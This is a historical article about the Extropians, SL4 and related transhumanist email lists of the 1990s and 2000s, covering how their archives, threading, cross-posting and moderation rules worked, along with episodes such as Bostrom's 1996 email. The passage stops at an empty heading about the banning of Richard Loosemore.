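# Transhumanist mailing lists of the mid-2000s and how they circulated risk catalogues and reading lists

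## What the lists were and who wrote on them

In the mid-2000s a few hundred people used public email lists to discuss superintelligent machines, molecular nanotechnology, radical life extension and human extinction. The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation in the United States, started the oldest of these, the Extropians list, in the early 1990s and continued it from 2003 as extropy-chat. Its best-known offshoot was SL4, a moderated list that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opened in 2000. Several people who later became prominent in the study of AI risk wrote on one or both lists, years before the subject had university centres or many people followed it.

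### Email discussion lists

A mailing list is an email address that forwards every message it receives to all its subscribers. To join, a person wrote to the list's owner or to a program that managed subscriptions, and the list's messages then arrived with their other email. People with other interests used mailing lists too. *Publicly Accessible Mailing Lists* (1996), a fourteen-part directory, has an entry for a list for fans of the Dallas Stars ice hockey team and its farm teams. The entry gives the organiser's address, the list's purpose and the word that new subscribers had to include in their joining message.

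Lists suited a scattered group with an unusual interest. Subscribers needed only an email account, and even a slow dial-up connection was enough. Messages had no practical length limit, so a subscriber could send several pages of argument and find several pages of rebuttal the next morning. The main alternatives in the 1990s were live chat rooms and Usenet newsgroups, a worldwide system of public message boards. Blogs were spreading by 2003 and drew away much of this conversation later in the decade. Facebook did not open to the general public until September 2006. The drawback of lists was volume, since every subscriber received every message. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) offers a daily digest to readers who want fewer emails.

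### Transhumanism and the Extropians list

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome ageing, limits on intelligence and other constraints of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in the 1950s for the idea that humanity could improve itself while remaining human. The philosopher Max More gave it its modern sense in 1990, when he wrote of philosophies that would guide people towards a "posthuman condition". Transhumanists were most interested in life extension, cryonics (storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision) and uploading (transferring a mind to a computer).

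One group called its version of this outlook "Extropy". More's friend Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, coined the word in January 1988 as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait of the movement by an AI researcher who knew some of its members, More and Bell published a magazine of the same name later that year in an edition of 50 copies. Goertzel dates the email list to 1991, the first Extropy conference to 1994 and the website to 1996. In *Re: Nextropians*, More (1999) was unsure whether the list had begun in 1991 or 1992.

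The institute's founding date is also uncertain. The FAQ gives 1988, but a letter from the institute's president gives 1990. The 1988 date may be when the magazine started.

Harvey Newstrom, a longtime subscriber quoted in Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: Nextropians*, recalled that only paying members could join the early list and that they could not copy postings to anyone else. By 1998 the list had a wider readership. In May of that year, More announced in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* that it would split into an open list and a "Select" list for members whose dues were up to date.

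Topics changed from month to month. When a subscriber complained in August 1996 that technical discussion had almost disappeared, the reply in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)* (1996) was that physics, neuroscience, computers or genetics might dominate for a while, followed by philosophy and culture. Politics was a constant topic. Goertzel judged the vast majority of Extropians to be radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. The Extropy Institute described its adherents more mildly, as people who generally preferred markets to central control but disagreed about the proper role of government, though it ruled out socialist, fascist and theocratic extropians.

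In 2003 the institute presented extropy-chat as the old list under a new name, open to members and non-members, with separate regional lists for places including Texas and Russia. A participant who wrote on both lists, commenting on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), recalls that the old list ran into technical trouble and that its members rebuilt it on a new platform, with many of the same people posting from the first month. The commonly used web archive of the old list ends about a year and a half before the extropy-chat archive begins, but this gap in the surviving copies does not show that subscribers stopped posting.

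On 3 May 2006 the institute's president, the artist Natasha Vita-More, told subscribers that the board had voted unanimously to close it because it regarded the mission as "essentially completed". In *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, Vita-More (2006) counted the two email lists among the institute's achievements and said the next task was to promote the Proactionary Principle, More's answer to the precautionary principle in technology policy. The institute published the same letter as *Support our future* on its website, which the board planned to turn into a reference library. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, remarked on the institute's libertarian following. The extropy-chat list continued after the closure, and people were still posting to it two decades later.

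### SL4 and the future shock levels

SL4 grew out of dissatisfaction with the Extropians list. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (April 1999) announced an earlier, narrower offshoot for people who wanted to bring about the singularity and were prepared to work on it. He praised the Extropians at their best but reported three persistent complaints about their list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. To address these, he chose to approve each member individually and limit the new list to projects, businesses and requests for help. He left philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable to the parent list.

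SL4 followed within a year and gave general discussion more room. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, which cites the list's archive, dates the first message to 6 February 2000. Messages from the spring of 2000 survive, so the date of "around 2001" in LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* must be wrong. In one, a subscriber forwarded a Washington Post article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that self-replicating technologies could bring "something like extinction" within two generations. Three weeks later, the head of a small software company replied with a proposal to automate basic human social traits so that they would survive the coming growth of machines (Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*). Both messages carry credit card advertisements at the foot, because the list then ran on a free commercial host.

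The name refers to the top of a scale that Yudkowsky published in 1999. The scale measured how radical a future technology a person could consider calmly. He took the phrase "future shock" from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book about people overwhelmed by rapid change.

| Level | What a person at this level can take calmly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | A mobile phone |
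| SL1 | The frontier of present technology, as technology magazines report it | Virtual reality |
| SL2 | The staples of serious science fiction | A medical cure for ageing |
| SL3 | Technologies that would remake the human body and mind | Uploading a person into a computer |
| SL4 | The end of life as people know it | An intelligence far beyond the human |

Most transhumanists belonged at SL3 on this scale. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggested in its notice *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that a reader had found the right level if the ones below seemed boring and the ones above seemed flaky. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) complained that almost everyone now used the scale to measure what fascinated people, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. By his measure, a New Age believer who marvelled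 at the pyramids scored about minus three.

SL4's subscribers were supposed to be past the stage of amazement, so that they could discuss superintelligence without first arguing over whether the idea was absurd. In practice this made it the strictest of the lists. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

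### Three terms

People on the lists used "singularity" in more than one sense. The FAQ credits two of these to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In the first, the singularity is a period when progress becomes so fast that nobody can reliably imagine beforehand what lies beyond it. In the second, it is the creation, through technology, of greater-than-human intelligence, which causes the acceleration. People on SL4 and at the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit founded around Yudkowsky's work in 2000, mostly used the second sense. The FAQ adds that some transhumanists did not find the notion useful at all.

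An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 paper that the lists cited often. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered over the following centuries. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed few people, because the damage would be permanent. The wider term "global catastrophic risk" covers disasters whether or not humanity could recover from them.

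Friendly AI, usually with a capital F, was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity. He developed the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which includes a glossary of more than forty pages. Goertzel and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler both endorsed it. Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky about a good deal in later years, and disputes on these lists were often between people who admired each other's work.

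### The neighbouring lists

The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998, had its own general discussion list, wta-talk. The list covered many of the same topics as extropy-chat but gave more attention to the association's affairs and public policy, and left-wing transhumanists were more comfortable there. The FAQ reflects how the Extropians saw them, describing "democratic transhumanists" as socialists who wanted government power to enforce equality.

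Goertzel ran the AGI list for people trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's. Its subscribers argued about architectures, knowledge representation and learning methods, and discussed the dangers of such a system mostly when they were discussing its design.

Small groups also came and went around these lists on free hosting services. OneList, where SL4 started, merged with its competitor eGroups. Yahoo bought the combined company in 2000 and renamed it Yahoo Groups. Anyone could open a list there in a few minutes, for news clippings, a local circle or a single topic, and this caused some friction. In an October 2001 message, *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*, More asked members to stop using the institute's abbreviation for lists it did not sponsor, and suggested that a group for extropian scuba divers should call itself "extropians-scuba".

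Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, announced another offshoot, the "everything" list, in January 1998 for the discussion of modal realism, the philosophical thesis that all possible worlds exist.

### How many wrote, and who

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announced a browsable copy of the old Extropians archive, gives the best count of its contents, at about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. That is around 45 messages a day and a mean of 65 per author. The total rose to 256,000 after the compiler added the archive of the later extropy-chat list, which therefore contributed about 126,000 messages over more than twenty years. The later list averaged far fewer messages, perhaps sixteen a day, but an average over two decades is a poor guide to how busy it was in 2005.

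These figures measure posting rather than readership, since subscribers who never posted don't appear in an archive. Someone who changed email address may be counted as two authors. The count for the 1990s is probably too low. McFadzean's *ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS* introduced the institute's complete web archive in April 2002, but that archive went back only to July 1996, leaving out the list's first four or five years.

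A few people matter most in the following sections. More wrote the principles that gave the Extropians their name and outlook, and Vita-More led the institute through its last years. Robin Hanson, an economist, brought the idea of prediction markets and regularly asked how incentives would affect any proposed future. Hal Finney was a cryptographic programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, wrote on almost everything, and Bostrom, also Swedish, turned several of the lists' subjects into academic philosophy. Yudkowsky, who had left school after about the seventh grade and taught himself, argued for Friendly AI. Goertzel was openly trying to build a thinking machine. Wei Dai had designed an early scheme for digital money and now preferred hard questions about probability and choice. Michael Anissimov, a younger futurist and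 blogger, was an SL4 regular who put much of his effort into explaining its ideas to outsiders.

The lists had many members in common. The Extropy Institute let SL4 use its server for SL4's first group chat in February 2002. SL4's chat page later stated that the two organisations were not affiliated, but that many of the same people used both their chat rooms and a third called "immortal".

### The 1990s list and its successors

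This overlap has encouraged later accounts to treat "the Extropians" as a single conversation that ran from the first issue of the magazine to the first AI safety institutes. Participants' memories also blur the separate lists and periods together. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* is by a former subscriber who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s and followed Yudkowsky to SL4. He or she names Finney, Hanson, Drexler, Goertzel and More among the big figures of the time, but is no longer sure which of them were on the list. The rosters of famous members that circulate today, which include Julian Assange, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, describe the 1990s list. Minsky and Kurzweil were also advisers to the institute in 2003, but that does not show that either wrote much on extropy-chat.

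The lists differed in access and in opinion about AI, as well as in membership. The list of the early 1990s was a members' club attached to a magazine, and its postings were private. Extropy-chat was open to anybody and had a public archive on the web. Yudkowsky's 1999 charter for the Singularitarian list committed its members to reaching the singularity "as fast as possible". On SL4, as the same former subscriber remembers it, a central question was whether a general AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued at length that it would be dangerous. A quotation from "the Extropians" about superintelligence may therefore mean nearly opposite things depending on whether it dates from 1999 or 2005.

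## How threads, cross-posting and public archives worked

Readers who want to date a quotation from one of these lists, or find out who was answering whom, now depend on web pages that software generated from the emails. These pages are good evidence of what people wrote, but weaker evidence of who read it and, occasionally, of when they wrote it.

### From sender to web page

A list's server usually sent each new message to subscribers within minutes. Some servers changed the message slightly first. For example, Extropy-chat's server added "[extropy-chat]" to the start of the subject line, which helped subscribers filter the list's mail into its own folder.

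An email's headers come before its text, and mail programs hide most of them. The From, To, Cc, Date and Subject lines are familiar, but three others do more to link messages into a thread. The sender's software gives each message a Message-ID, a string that no other message should share. When somebody replies, the mail program copies that string into the reply's In-Reply-To header. The References header lists the Message-IDs of the whole chain back to the first message, or a shortened version if the thread is long. Several people can answer the same message, so threads often branch.

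Writers also quoted the lines they were answering, each with a ">" in front, and typed their response underneath. If the other person replied, the old lines gained a second ">". A subscriber who had deleted the earlier emails could still follow the argument, though after a few rounds the quotations could be longer than the new text.

The last step was the archive, where a program turned each message into a web page that people who had never subscribed could read. The old Extropians archive and SL4's both used Hypermail, which Tom Gruber first wrote in 1994 for an early internet company. In *Hypermail*, Gruber credits the program with the convention that every message should have its own web address. His colleague Kevin Hughes rewrote it and released it for free. In his release announcement, Hughes promised that each page would link automatically to the next and previous messages, the message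 being answered and the next one in the thread. Hypermail's manual describes four indexes, which sorted the messages by date, thread, subject and author. Extropy-chat used a similar program, Pipermail.

### How the software recognised a thread

According to Hypermail's FAQ, the program looked first for an In-Reply-To header and then for a References header. If a message had neither, it searched for an earlier message with the same subject and listed the match as a "maybe" reply. Andrew Kuchling described the same order for Pipermail while he was still writing it (1996, quoted in *Re: LYNX-DEV Re: reorganizing the lynx-archive*).

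Hypermail also had an option to thread messages by their quoted text. With it on, Hypermail searched the previous 500 messages for the passage that a new message quoted, and the longest match overrode the headers. According to the FAQ, "this rule may deserve further thought".

In January 2002 a member of the Extropians list said that he had saved about ten years of email in the hope that someone would write software to turn quotations into links. Another member replied that Hypermail ignored quotations, then read the FAQ and corrected himself the same day (Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Email archiving*). The full subject line of the correction was "Re: Email archiving [was Re: Stop the "John in Alaska" thread title!]". People used "was" this way to rename a conversation that had drifted while keeping its connection to the original thread.

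Renaming threads helped readers but split discussions in any index sorted by subject. The Extropians' *By Subject* page for August 2000 covers 1,633 messages, about 53 a day. One discussion of the activist Jeremy Rifkin's call for a "worldwide moratorium" on genetically modified organisms appears under six slightly different titles, because people dropped an apostrophe or a colon, or cut the subject line short. It appears a seventh time as the origin of a thread about permaculture. The thread "Limits of tolerance" has two entries because one version of the title is missing a space.

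Mail programs in other languages added to the confusion by marking replies with prefixes other than "Re:". Scandinavian programs wrote "SV:" and Italian ones "R:", and the August 2000 index lists "SV: Obsolesence of Intellectual Property" apart from its thread. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2001), the email standard in force in 2006, derives "Re:" from the Latin *res*, "in the matter of", and warns that other strings can have "undesirable consequences".

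Dates could be wrong as well. The same index gives the month's first message as July 1996 and its last as February 2036, presumably because some subscribers' computer clocks were set wrong. Errors of only a day or two are harder to notice, and they can make a reply appear before the message it answers.

### One announcement, eight addresses

Cross-posting means sending one message to several lists at once, so that replies can travel among them. In *Two draft papers*, sent on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) announced drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. He addressed the message to SL4 and copied it to seven other addresses: the World Transhumanist Association's wta-talk, extropy-chat, Goertzel's AGI list, an address for the Singularity Institute's volunteers, and the Yahoo groups transhumantech, sing and bafuture.

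The surviving copy came through extropy-chat, since its subject line has that list's prefix. Its Message-ID is 44830B56.3080003@pobox.com. The first eight characters are a hexadecimal count of the seconds since the start of 1970. The count is 1,149,438,806, which gives 16:33:26 Greenwich time on 4 June 2006. The Date header gives the same time, written as 9:33:26 a.m., seven hours behind Greenwich. The sender's computer generated both, so they would have matched even if its clock had been wrong.

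Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose work one of the chapters criticised, replied the next day. He sent his reply to SL4, wta-talk, extropy-chat and the AGI list, but not to the other four addresses. He may not have belonged to them, and many lists accepted mail only from subscribers. Someone who read only bafuture would therefore have seen the announcement but none of the dispute that followed.

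Three days later the discussion split. Robin Lee Powell, an SL4 subscriber, had challenged Hibbard about what a machine would count as human happiness, and the two exchanged messages only on SL4. Hibbard's message from the afternoon of 8 June contains lines with six ">" marks, which show that the thread had already run to six messages in little more than a day. Robin Hanson then sent extropy-chat a long criticism of a different part of the chapter (Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*).

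| Date in June 2006 | Writer | SL4 | wta-talk, extropy-chat and AGI | The other four addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Hibbard | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | Hibbard | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | Hibbard, answering Powell | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | Hanson | Unknown | Extropy-chat; the others unknown | Unknown |
| 12 | Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | No |
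| 15 | Hibbard | Yes | Yes | No |

A reader following the argument on extropy-chat would have gone straight from Hibbard's message of 7 June to Yudkowsky's answer of 12 June. They would not have learned from either message that Hibbard had explained his idea of happiness at some length to a different audience between those dates.

A technical setting may have caused the split. The copies Hibbard saved have a Reply-To header with SL4's address, whether he or Yudkowsky wrote the message, so SL4's server probably added it. If so, anyone who pressed "reply" on an SL4 copy wrote to SL4 alone and had to choose "reply to all" to reach the other lists, so Powell may not have meant to narrow the audience.

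Hanson's entry is uncertain because Pipermail's page leaves out the To and Cc lines. The page shows the writer, time and text, but it does not establish whether SL4's subscribers received the message. Full headers may also omit recipients, since Resnick's standard allows blind copies. The table therefore records the addresses that the writers showed one another, and other people may have received copies.

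### Links, newcomers and dated statements

Once a message had its own web address, people could cite it as they would an article. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) brings the scattered argument together by linking, in order, to the announcement, Hibbard's three rounds of criticism, Yudkowsky's two replies and the side discussion on SL4. The page is the easiest way to follow the exchange, but it is one side's account. It opens with Hibbard's case against the chapter, leaves out Hanson and ends with Hibbard's last message.

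In 1998, Hanson picked fifteen posts from a long debate about Vinge's idea of the singularity and put them on his university web page. In one, Finney (1998) suggested that people might predict a little of what superhuman minds would do, much as ants can predict some of what humans do. A visitor could read the selection in an evening without going through the rest of that month's email.

Links also saved regular members from repeating explanations. They could answer a newcomer with the address of an old message or an introductory document, which was a practical necessity on SL4 because the list had a rule against reopening settled topics. In his June 2006 announcement, Yudkowsky called the chapter on AI the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and said that any links to his earlier *Creating Friendly AI* "should be redirected here". Kuchling had made a more general case for this in 1996,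 on a list for users of the Lynx web browser. He thought it was hopeless to try to make people structure their emails and preferred to spend the time on a list of common questions, a better archive and better search tools.

Archives made it easy to confront people with what they had written years earlier. In July 2006 the AI researcher Eric Baum quoted several sentences from an essay Yudkowsky had written in 2002. Yudkowsky replied by listing disagreements between "Eliezer-2006" and "Eliezer-2002". He no longer allowed himself to call intelligence "complex" unless he could specify how, but he still defended most of the quoted passage. Hibbard had objected to similar treatment in June, complaining that Yudkowsky had criticised a 2001 proposal that Hibbard had since revised in print.

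An archive can also show that an argument changed little over the years. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a message on the Extropians list, one writer quotes another who asked why an isolated AI should be expected to find a long series of easy improvements to itself. Hanson asked Yudkowsky almost the same question in his message of June 2006. *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023) checks forecasts that Drexler and six other Extropians made in 1995. Its author read the old list and was surprised to find so much of the present debate about AI and existential risk already there in 1996.

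### Dead links, hidden pages and scattered authors

This system worked only as long as the pages stayed online and people could find them. Messages on the lists contained many links to articles and home pages, and most of those links no longer work. The messages have often outlasted the documents they discussed, so a reader may find a careful criticism of an essay but not the essay itself.

Some archives were online but hard to find. The site with the main copy of the old Extropians archive had a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask search engines to stay away, so its pages did not appear in Google. Anyone who already knew the address could still read tens of thousands of messages there.

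Even a complete archive covered only one list, while people moved among several, so no single author index would have brought together the ideas of someone such as Wei Dai. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists him on the Cypherpunks list, a forum for cryptography and privacy, from 1994 to 1996, on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on his own "everything" list from 1998 to 2010 and on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, before he moved to the discussion site LessWrong. The timeline mainly counts posts that started a thread, so it probably misses substantial replies to other people.

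### How the archives survived

In June 1999, Yudkowsky got the impression from someone that nobody had kept the Extropians list's early messages. Writing much of his reaction in capital letters, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and called the messages source material for future schoolbooks. More replied, "Eliezer, relax!" and said that he had practically everything since the list began and believed at least two other people did too.

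A few people had private copies of the messages on their computers, but nobody else could use them. Public access came later and in pieces. Notices at the foot of the surviving Extropians pages show that Hypermail generated many of them in batches in November 2002 and January 2003, including pages for messages that were already several years old. So the archive people browse today was partly reconstructed from stored mail.

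In 2011, a proposal to close the SL4 list, by then nearly silent, led to a discussion on LessWrong about its archive. One participant did not mind if posting ended but asked for the old pages to stay online so that people could keep linking to individual messages. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that the domain name alone would cost at least eight dollars every year, and guessed that the site would be gone by 2030. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of web pages, had SL4's pages only up to February 2009.

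Dai offered to load the messages into Google Groups, where people could search them by author. His own collection began in 2002, so he asked for a complete one as a mailbox file, a format mail programs use to store raw messages. Someone instead supplied a copy of SL4's web pages, made in May 2011. Dai was reluctant to use it because he would have had to turn the pages back into emails. He had asked Yudkowsky for the original file some years before and received no answer.

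Dai eventually put up a mirror of the archive on another site. Its pages date from July 2013, and at least one differs from what subscribers received. In the mirror, Yudkowsky's July 2006 message to Baum ends with the web address intelligence.org beside his title at the Singularity Institute. He had signed with singinst.org the month before, and the institute did not change its name until 2013. Someone evidently replaced the old address with the new one throughout the archive. The link still works as a result, but the email now contains an address that Yudkowsky could not have written in 2006.

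In the spring of 2012, Dai had already copied the Extropians archive to GitHub, a free hosting service for programmers, and submitted the copy to Google because search engines could not index the source. He first asked whether anyone saw a reason not to. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had collected the posts from 1998 onwards while researching the history of ideas about AI risk. Dai had noticed that the files also included messages from 1996 and 1997, although Muehlhauser had written that everything before 1998 was private by agreement among the subscribers and that publishing it would require permission from all of them.

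The most convenient version, an interactive explorer, appeared in 2026. A programmer who had never been on the list built it with help from the AI model Claude, and it supplied the message counts given earlier. It plots the messages on a map, with those on similar subjects close together, and highlights the rest of a thread when the reader points to one message. Readers can look up a topic cluster, tag or author. Each old link has an Internet Archive link beside it, in case the page is missing and a copy exists there, and a glossary explains jargon that has gone out of use.

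### Bostrom's 1996 email

Each of these rescues also made it easier to find messages that their writers regretted. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, joined a thread on the Extropians list about offensive styles of communication. As an example of blunt speech that he liked, he wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites" and said that he thought it true. He then used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the sentence. Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism turned critic, found the message about 26 years later (Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). Longtermism, which Bostrom's work had helped to inspire, is the view that protecting the long-run future is a central moral priority.

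Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish the email and published it himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, he called the email "disgusting", said it did not represent his views "then or now", and added that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. A reader who follows a link to a single message may not see an apology later in the thread.

Bostrom also wrote that the list had been unmoderated and that its good ideas had long since appeared elsewhere in more readable form, so it would probably have been best for the rest to be "buried and forgotten". Yudkowsky had felt nearly the opposite in 1999. Bostrom's position has some merit, since people wrote to the early list as members of a club, and his email came from the years of the archive that Muehlhauser had believed were private. But historians would have lost a good deal without the archive, because the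 published versions of the ideas do not show who first objected to them or what else the same people were willing to say to one another.

Writers who didn't want to leave a lasting record had few options. By default, Hypermail left out any message with the header "X-No-Archive: yes", but the writer had to remember to add it before sending. The header didn't affect copies in subscribers' mailboxes or replies that quoted the text.

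Much of the criticism in 2023 concerned the apology as well as the email. Bostrom had written in the apology that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was unjust and could produce differences in cognitive ability. He said he had no particular interest in whether genes contributed to differences between groups, and left that question to people with more relevant knowledge. A commenter on *Linkpost*, a discussion page on the Effective Altruism Forum, read this passage as a coded signal and the whole document as damage control, and suspected that Bostrom still held the old views to some degree. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, on the same forum, described debating race and IQ as "exceptionally emotionally tough". The press covered the story within days, and Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected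 it with earlier charges that longtermist thought was eugenicist. Bostrom had rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" in the apology, while supporting wide parental choice over genetic screening.

Oxford University, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, suspended him and investigated. On 10 August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said no when he asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure. Ough's account gives that answer some support, because the institute's conflict with its faculty was already serious in late 2020, when the university stopped it from hiring.

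## List rules and moderation

The Extropians list of 1996 had detailed rules and a procedure for dealing with people who broke them, though nobody seems to have screened messages before they went out. Bostrom's description of the list as unmoderated is therefore only partly right. David McFadzean (1996), who managed the list, posted the full rules on 4 October in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, after a subscriber who had lost them asked to see them again. SL4's moderators later set a higher standard for writing and were quicker to tell people that they belonged elsewhere.

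### The Extropians' private legal code

Every new subscriber received a welcome message with the rules and a notice that posts would appear in a public archive and that others might forward them. So the list was no longer private by the autumn of 1996, though Muehlhauser later believed it had been private before 1998.

Several rules dealt with volume. McFadzean asked subscribers to quote only a couple of lines from earlier messages. Anyone who insisted on sending a "me-too" reply or a personal attack had to do it by private email. The list's software directed every reply to the whole list, so subscribers had to type in the address by hand to answer one person privately.

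Subject-line prefixes helped readers skip posts they didn't want. Polls had to begin with "POLL:", and posts about the list or its rules with "META:", as More's 1998 announcement of the split did. Other prefixes, such as "PHIL:", "MATH:" and "CHAT:", were optional.

The rules on quarrels were the most elaborate. They forbade fighting and insults, and a "private legal code" made the list's administrator the judge and provided an adjudicator to hear appeals. Members who felt insulted could ignore the message, reply off the list or file a formal complaint asking for a judgment against the other person. They could not defend themselves in public. Even telling the list that they would no longer read someone's posts counted as a new attack, and the administrator could censure or remove them for it. The arrangement amounted to private law by contract, with continued subscription counting as consent,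 which suited a list with so many libertarians.

Members sometimes intervened in quarrels instead of leaving them to the judge, although the 1996 rules made it an offence to join somebody else's fight. In January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) publicly rebuked a subscriber, Robert Owen, because he thought Owen had claimed the right to judge another member, E. Shaun Russell, on the basis of their ages. Yudkowsky called this an unacceptable argument and not very acceptable behaviour. He added that Russell had been on the list longer than he had, so by his own instincts Russell was the one entitled to judge.

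### "Debating the basics"

The most consequential Extropian rule limited the list to exchanging new information and techniques, so the list was not "a forum for debating the basics". McFadzean's examples of such debates were arguments for socialised medicine and for dying a natural death at sixty. Members did not ban these arguments outright, but past experience suggested that members would refute and then ignore them.

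The welcome message included a long explanation by Hal Finney of why newcomers with questions would usually be told to read a book first. He said nobody could convincingly answer a question about whether immortality was possible in a page or two. He welcomed disagreement from people who had done the reading and still thought the ideas impractical, because the two sides would have common ground and the Extropians needed to know about practical obstacles while there was time to solve them.

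He treated moral disagreement differently. He thought that people who did not agree with breaking through the limits on human life would probably gain nothing from the list, and that most people found the ideas either attractive or abhorrent from the start. He called arguing that governments were good or death desirable "a waste of everyone's time" and said it led to serious flaming. The rule therefore protected both a body of background knowledge and a set of values, and reading more would have helped a newcomer only with the knowledge.

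It is unclear how much of this code extropy-chat kept after 2003. The new list was open to non-members from the start and offered a daily digest, which made the volume of messages easier to manage without anyone having to write less. Some habits evidently continued, since Vita-More's notice of the institute's closure in May 2006 still began with the prefix "ANNOUNCE:", though this is weak evidence that the judge and the adjudicator were still active.

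### SL4 and the reader's time

SL4's written standards, in a version from September 2002, were shorter and sterner.

| Subject | Extropians, 1996 | SL4, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a first message | Read the list for a while | Read it for a week, or read some archived messages |
| Quoting | A couple of lines | Never the entire message |
| Short replies | No "me-too" messages | No one-line replies |
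| Prose | No rule | Correct spelling, grammar, punctuation and capitals |
| Format | An email address in the signature, if possible | No HTML and no attachments |
| Basic or repeated topics | Members refute them, then ignore them | Moderators may refer the writer to the archives or to another list |

SL4's rule against repetition was stricter than the Extropians'. It covered anything the list had discussed even once and anything the moderators thought posters should already know. The list also expected scientific literacy. Someone unsure whether humans had evolved could read SL4, but could expect to be barred from posting after one message.

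The moderators justified the rules on prose with a calculation. About 200 people read the list. If a writer spent one minute on corrections that saved each reader two seconds, the readers together saved 400 seconds, for a net gain of 340 seconds. At two seconds per reader, the extra minute would have saved time overall on any list with more than thirty readers.

The same reasoning explains the rule against repetition. If 200 readers each spent one minute on a message, they spent more than three hours in total, so a beginner's question could take up far more time than the beginner would have needed to find the answer in the archive.

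However, the calculation assumes that everyone read every message, and it leaves out the value of messages that people decided not to send. It also assumes that writing good prose takes a minute. A LessWrong reader who relied on online translators objected years later that this was true only for fluent writers of English. Others would need several years of study, which is harder to justify by a saving of two seconds per reader.

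SL4 called its method of enforcement "sniper-based moderation". The name came from a subscriber, Mike Deering, who had said he expected a moderator to act like a sheepdog herding the outlying members, not like a sniper picking them off. The moderators quoted him in the policy as an accurate, though unintended, summary of their philosophy. They left most threads alone and occasionally stopped one person, rather than repeatedly stepping in to bring threads back to the topic.

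### Crocker's Rules

Many subscribers also thought that softening criticism wasted time and made it less clear. They could choose to declare Crocker's Rules, which gave everyone else permission to write to them as informatively as possible, without trying to be nice. According to text from SL4's website, preserved in a reader's saved excerpts (Histre, *Crocker's Rules*), anyone who declared the rules accepted full responsibility for the operation of their own mind, and "if you're offended, it's your fault".

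The rules are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer who posted on the Extropians list and, according to LessWrong's wiki page *Crocker's Rules*, later helped to form Wikipedia's early rules. "Crocker's Rules" was already the subject line of an Extropians thread in September 1999, some months before SL4 opened. Another member had recommended a maxim from computer protocols: be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Crocker (1999), in *Re: Crocker's Rules*, replied that he tried to do that, but complained about recipients so fragile that they took offence at "the simple honest content of the message". He agreed that politeness, like pain, had evolved for good reasons, but hoped people could transcend both.

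Someone then asked whether a writer's attitude to the audience wasn't part of a message's honest content. A few hours later, Crocker partly conceded. He wrote that because language depends on social convention, nobody can escape the social implications of using it, though he lamented this.

The version of Crocker's Rules on SL4's site had two safeguards. Declaring the rules meant that others could stop worrying about whether they were being insulting, but it did not give them permission to insult the person who declared them. It also did not entitle that person to be blunt in return. Crocker himself insisted that people could adopt the rules only for themselves, not impose them on a forum. These limits are easy to forget in an argument, where a blunt writer may start to see the other side's offence as a weakness even though the other side never adopted the rules.

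### The banning of Richard Loosemore

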